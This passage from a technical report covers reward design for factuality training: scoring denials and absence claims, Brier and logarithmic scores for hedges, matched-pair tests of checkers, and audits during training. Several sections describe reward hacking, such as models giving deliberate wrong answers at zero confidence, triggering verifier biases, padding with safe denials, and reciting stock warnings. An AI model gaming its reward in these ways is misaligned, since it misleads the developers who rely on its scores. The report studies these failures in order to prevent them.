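If the strongest support for "Marand studied in Paris" is 0.05 and the strongest contradiction is 0.90, the affirmative scores −0.85 and the denial scores +0.85. If the source contains nothing about her studies, support and contradiction are both close to zero and the verdict is undecided. The grader should store both values, not just their difference, because two sources that disagree (0.90 support and 0.90 contradiction) also give a score of zero.

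HallDetect can flag a whole answer because a single claim scores near zero, so it would handle a true absence claim badly. A grader that keeps "undecided" as a separate verdict avoids this problem.

For an absence claim, the grader first looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it applies CROWN-QA's rule by comparing the source's coverage with the scope field. The completeness certificate is one possible format for this comparison.

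The developer also has to write down what it means when a source doesn't mention a fact. One reasonable choice is the local closed-world reading, with a list of the sources that count as complete for each kind of fact. Vosoughi and colleagues recommend that the training reward and every checker used for evaluation follow the same stated convention, and that researchers report results under more than one convention if the conclusions depend on the choice. A program should apply the rule wherever possible, since some checkers in their study ignored a written instruction about blanks.

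### Scoring a hedge

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and the actual outcome and returns a score. As *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains, the rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. A familiar example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

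Brier score = (q − o)²

Lower is better. Suppose a model writes that Marand probably studied in Paris and gives this a probability of 0.6. The score is 0.16 if she did and 0.36 if she did not. If claims like this one are true 60% of the time, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Stating 0.9 would give 0.33, and stating certainty would give 0.40. In general, if the true probability is p:

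expected Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the stated probability q, and it is smallest when q equals p. By contrast, a rule that awards q points for a true claim and 1 − q for a false one is not proper, because at p = 0.6 its expected score is highest when q = 1.

Logarithmic scores are also proper and penalize confident errors more than the Brier score does. A false claim stated with a probability of 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic penalty of 4.6. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. *LoVeC* (2025) uses a logarithmic score to compare a model's confidence in each statement of a long answer with how factual the statement is.

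#### Keeping the model from giving up

Because a model can be perfectly calibrated and always wrong, the reward also needs a term for being right:

reward = o − k(q − o)²

If the model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). If k is 1, this equals p², so the expected reward rises with the chance of being right. If k is 2, it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and one half. The model does better on these hard questions by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

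*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tested this with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. One of its tests supplies sources with each question but removes two at random, which makes the question harder if the removed ones were relevant. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
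|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score, k = 1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 under the rewards that theory predicts a model can exploit. The size of the effect varied. With k = 2, accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems but fell to zero on another.

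#### Long answers

A long answer contains many claims, and training has to link the reward to the confidence in each one. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, had Llama-3.1-8B list its claims with a confidence for each, then tried to train accuracy and confidence together. The reward for each claim was:

o + 1 − (o − q)² − ε

Here ε is a fixed penalty per claim that discourages padding. About 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true. Liu and Wang give two reasons. The first is that most claims became true as training progressed, so high confidence was usually safe. The second is that group comparison gives a weak signal about confidence, because two answers to the same prompt contain different claims and their rewards differ mainly in how many of those claims are true.

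Another weakness of the formula is that, with ε at 0.6 (the value in the main experiments), a false claim still earns 0.4 if the model gives it zero confidence. The trained model's accuracy was high, so it probably made few such claims.

Liu and Wang got better results by training confidence first, on pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidences. They then trained accuracy with a reward that did not affect the words and numbers expressing confidence. The chance that a true claim received higher confidence than a false one was 0.667, compared with 0.621 for the best version that trained confidence and accuracy together. Guessing would give 0.5. The Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.195 compared with 0.188, but Liu and Wang put more weight on the first measure because a model can get a fairly good Brier score by giving every claim the average probability.

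For long answers, the Brier score is safer as a test, or in a separate training stage, than as one term in a combined reward. A grader also needs a number for every hedge. The policy can output this number, as in these experiments, or the developer can assign fixed values to words, such as 0.5 for "may" and 0.8 for "probably". Fixed values are easier to apply to ordinary prose, but readers may interpret the words differently.

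### Grading one answer in two ways

Suppose somebody asks who can take Selvatine, a fictional asthma drug, and at what dose. A model answers: "Selvatine is approved for adults with asthma. It is not approved for children under 12. No trial has tested it in children. It is not an antibiotic. The usual dose is probably 10 mg a day."

The official label confirms the approval for adults and the 10 mg dose, limits approval to patients aged 12 and over, and describes the drug as a bronchodilator. A web search finds no trial in children, but the search is incomplete.

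Before grading, the developer lists two affirmative points that a good answer needs, the approved use and the dose, and two negative ones: the drug is not approved for children under 12, and it does not stop an asthma attack that has already begun. The answer leaves out the warning about attacks.

Plain factual precision, with a verifier that reads the label correctly and requires evidence for the absence claim, is 4/5, or 0.80. The proposed scheme gives each claim points according to the formula above with k at 1, where q is 1 for a claim stated without a hedge:

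points = o − (q − o)²

A plain true claim scores 1 and a plain false one scores -1. Undecided claims score 0, as do true claims that match no required point.

| Claim | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Approved for adults with asthma | Supported, required | 1 |
| Not approved for children under 12 | Supported, required | 1 |
| No trial in children | Undecided | 0 |
| Not an antibiotic | Supported, not required | 0 |
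| Dose probably 10 mg (q = 0.8) | Supported, required | 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 |
| Does not stop an attack that has begun | Missing | 0 |

The affirmative score is 1.96 points out of 2, or 0.98. The negative score is 1 out of 2, or 0.50. The developer can report the two scores separately and use their average, 0.74, as the reward.

The difference between the two methods is clearer when the model changes its answer.

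| Change to the answer | Factual precision | Proposed score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Deletes the absence claim | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Adds ten safe denials ("It is not a vaccine") | 14/15 = 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Adds the missing warning about attacks | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Says the drug is approved for children under 12 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.24 |

Ten useless denials raise factual precision more than the one warning a patient needs, while only the warning raises the proposed score. In the last row, the false statement contradicts a required negative, so the grader deducts a point for that negative and the negative score falls to −0.50.

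A fixed penalty per claim, like the one Liu and Wang use, would not solve the padding problem alone. With a penalty of 0.6, a safe denial that the verifier accepts 95% of the time still earns 0.35 on average, and the model can write as many as it likes. The list of required points makes such denials worthless. But all these figures depend on correct verdicts and a good list, and nobody has trained a model with this reward.

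### Testing the checker on matched pairs

Before training, the developer needs to know whether the checker can tell true negative claims from false ones. Overall accuracy can hide a failure to do this. If 900 of 1,000 negative claims are true, a checker that accepts 90% of the true ones and 85% of the false ones is 82.5% accurate, yet it rejects only 15 of the 100 false claims.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
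|---|---|---|
| 900 true negatives | 810 | 90 |
| 100 false negatives | 85 | 15 |

(A false negative here means a negative claim that is false.)

The checker classifies 810 + 15 = 825 claims correctly, an accuracy of 82.5%, while accepting every claim would give an accuracy of 90%. Of the 895 claims the checker accepts, 90.5% are true, compared with 90% of all claims, so its approval barely raises the probability that a claim is true.

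Matched pairs reveal this because every true claim has a false partner. This checker accepts 90% of the true claims and rejects 15% of the false ones, so its pair-level Youden index is 0.90 + 0.15 − 1 = 0.05. A checker that ignores the evidence would score 0. Vosoughi and colleagues also write the index as the share of pairs with both verdicts right minus the share with both wrong. For negative claims, the index equals t − f, which determines how much a policy gains by making its negatives true. Mistral-7B's verdicts in NegHalu give an index of about 0.03.

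#### What an index of 0.05 means

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difference a checker reports between two models is the true difference multiplied by the checker's index. If 90% of one model's negatives are true and only 70% of another's are, a checker with an index of 0.05 will report a gap of one percentage point instead of twenty. In one of the paper's examples, where only 8.3% of cases were violations, one judge had an accuracy of 90% and an index of 0.49, while another had an accuracy of 85% and an index of 0.61. Someone choosing by accuracy would have picked the judge that was worse at separating violations from the rest.

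The index also affects training speed. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a policy that produces good or bad outputs and a checker that makes random errors. The policy improves if the index is above zero, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. The speed is proportional to the index divided by the standard deviation of the reward. When half of the outputs are bad, a checker that accepts 90% of good outputs and 85% of bad ones would make learning about 13 times slower than a perfect checker would. In experiments with a small Qwen model on Python tasks, with errors added on purpose, the direction of learning changed at zero, as predicted.

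Real checkers' errors are often systematic. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers in reinforcement learning and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a policy can learn to trigger systematic ones. In one experiment, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A factuality checker might similarly accept any sentence that begins "There is no known". A high average index would not rule this out, so a developer should also test the checker on false claims that begin with stock phrases like this one.

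Two checkers with the same index can also affect a policy differently. With an index of 0.3, a policy reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8% for error-free rewards. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, so the effects may differ in size for factual writing.

#### Building the pairs

Polarity pairs keep the evidence fixed and change only whether the claim affirms or denies something. For each fact, the developer can write a true affirmative, a false affirmative, a true denial and a false denial. If the source says that Marand spent all her student years in Vienna, the four claims are "Marand studied in Vienna", "Marand studied in Paris", "Marand did not study in Paris" and "Marand did not study in Vienna". A checker biased against "not" will do well on the affirmatives and badly on the true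 denials.

Grammatical rules can easily produce negated sentences, but many have to be discarded. Yoon and colleagues built 126,756 pairs of questions with and without a negation, then checked them for grammar, ambiguity and whether the negation applied to the intended part. They discarded 17%, leaving 105,048. A factuality test must also check that the evidence rules out the statement being negated.

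Coverage pairs can follow the design of CROWN-QA, which changes only the source's coverage. Min, Edemacu and colleagues used four kinds of mismatch between the question and a complete source: a different period, level of a hierarchy, group of people or attribute. For the claim about trials in children, the complete list might stop in 2020, cover only one company's trials, include only adults or list approvals instead of trials. Min and colleagues rejected items that a model could solve by spotting an obvious difference in wording, such as two different years.

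The developer should calculate the index separately for plain denials, exceptions, "neither ... nor" claims and absence claims, because good results on one kind can hide failures on another. If errors on the two members of a pair are independent, an index of 0.05 measured on 100 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 0.09, and reducing the margin to 0.05 requires about 330 pairs of each kind.

### Monitoring during training

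A checker that passes these tests can still fail later, because training changes what the policy writes. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier, tested outside reinforcement learning, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They recommend measuring the false-positive and false-negative rates, or the Youden index, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trusted score alongside the reward.

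*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) gives an example from programming, where tests sometimes accept wrong code. Outputs written during training exposed faulty tests in 74 tasks that an audit before training had marked as clean because it checked too few samples.

The simplest way to track negatives is to count the denials and absence claims the policy writes at each checkpoint, both per answer and as a share of all claims. Either number can mislead. For example, if answers shrink from 30 claims to 14 and denials from 3 to 1.4, the share stays at 10% even though the number of denials per answer has fallen by more than half. The developer should also record the verdicts, since a growing number of undecided absence claims suggests that the policy is learning to exploit a weakness in the search.

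Next, a second checker should score the saved outputs, as in the study by Vosoughi and colleagues. A program that looks up facts in a database, or a checker with a different source of evidence, is a better choice than a second language model, which may repeat the first one's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they provided only about two independent votes. The second checker should use the same rule for silence as the first, or some of their disagreement will come from the difference in rules.

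People then need to check some of the denials that the grader accepted, using stronger evidence than it had. It is better to sample 100 accepted denials at each audit than to sample from all claims, because if one claim in twenty is a denial, a random sample of 200 claims contains only about ten. If none of the 100 is false, the true rate of false denials among those accepted is very probably below 3%. Two people should label each denial, because such judgments are difficult. The two researchers who labelled 300 VeriScore claims for Amatya and colleagues agreed on 78% of them, and both thought that 24 were not claims.

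The audits need to start early. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted biases in a judge, and policies began to exploit most of them after 68 to 478 training steps. Occasional access to a perfect checker did not fix such problems. In another experiment, using one every ten steps only turned a permanent stall into a delay, and preventing collapse required using it every two steps. A developer can therefore use audits to decide when to stop and repair the grader, but not as a substitute for repairing it.

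### Costs and new ways to cheat

Each extra field adds errors. If an extractor fills in each of five fields correctly 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 86% of the records are entirely correct. Polarity errors are especially harmful because they reverse the verdict. In a set of 950 affirmatives and 50 denials, an extractor that gets polarity wrong 2% of the time would record 19 affirmatives as denials and one denial as an affirmative, so 19 of the 68 recorded denials, or 28%, would be wrong. A simple program could catch many of these by flagging any recorded denial whose original sentence contains no negative word, though it would also flag real denials such as "She refused the post".

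Checking takes longer too. A grader based on HallDetect's method would need up to 620 comparisons for an answer with 20 claims, although each uses a model with only 435 million parameters, which fits in under a gigabyte of graphics memory. Absence claims also require a counterexample search and a coverage check. Running the slower checks only where necessary saves a lot of time. Gupta and Joshi report that each training step took 6% longer when a small second verifier was consulted only after a rule had rejected an answer, and 25.7% longer with another combination of rules and a model.

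A policy can also exploit the new scheme in at least three ways:

- **Unlikely guesses.** A required point stated with an honest probability of 0.1 still earns 0.01 on average, so the policy gains by filling answers with long shots. Charging 0.25 per claim would make a claim worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely to be true.
- **Stock warnings.** If "not approved for children under 12" is true of 80% of the drugs in the training set, reciting it every time earns 0.6 points on average. Pairs of similar drugs with opposite answers would remove this advantage.
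- **Tiny scopes.** "The first page of the label mentions no trial in children" is easy to prove and nearly useless. It earns nothing unless someone carelessly words a required point so that it matches.

Scoring each hedge's probability removes the need to limit hedging by word count, and so closes a loophole in graders that rely on such limits. *ClaimDiff-RL* allows one unpenalized hedge per 90 words, so a policy can add another by writing 90 more words.

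The list of required points is the weakest part of the proposal, because somebody has to decide in advance which negatives matter, and a useful denial that nobody anticipated earns no credit. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a strong judge scored answers against checklists during training. Judges without the checklists still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so accurate checking did not make up for a poor checklist. Vosoughi and colleagues' penalty for unmentioned findings is also a warning, because it produced complete checklists that were no more accurate.

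A more accurate checker may also bring only small gains. In one mathematics experiment in the same review, replacing a standard checker with a far more accurate one improved the trained model by 0.8 points. Other uses of the same labels may work better than a reward. Luo and colleagues labelled the steps of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then trained the model on examples that kept only the reliable content. Qwen3-8B's average combined VeriScore rose from 65.6 to 69.1, while reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward left it at 65.2. However, VeriScore supplied both the labels and the final scores, so any unfairness to negatives would affect both. In a single comparison by Vosoughi and colleagues, training a checklist model directly on the labels raised the rule-based program's index by 15.1 points, compared with 9.7 for reinforcement learning.

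The matched pairs and the monitoring don't require changing the reward, so a developer can add them to an existing grader first. If the checker already separates true denials from false ones well and the number of denials stays steady during training, the full claim record may not be worth the effort. An index near zero for denials would justify rebuilding the verifier before doing any training.
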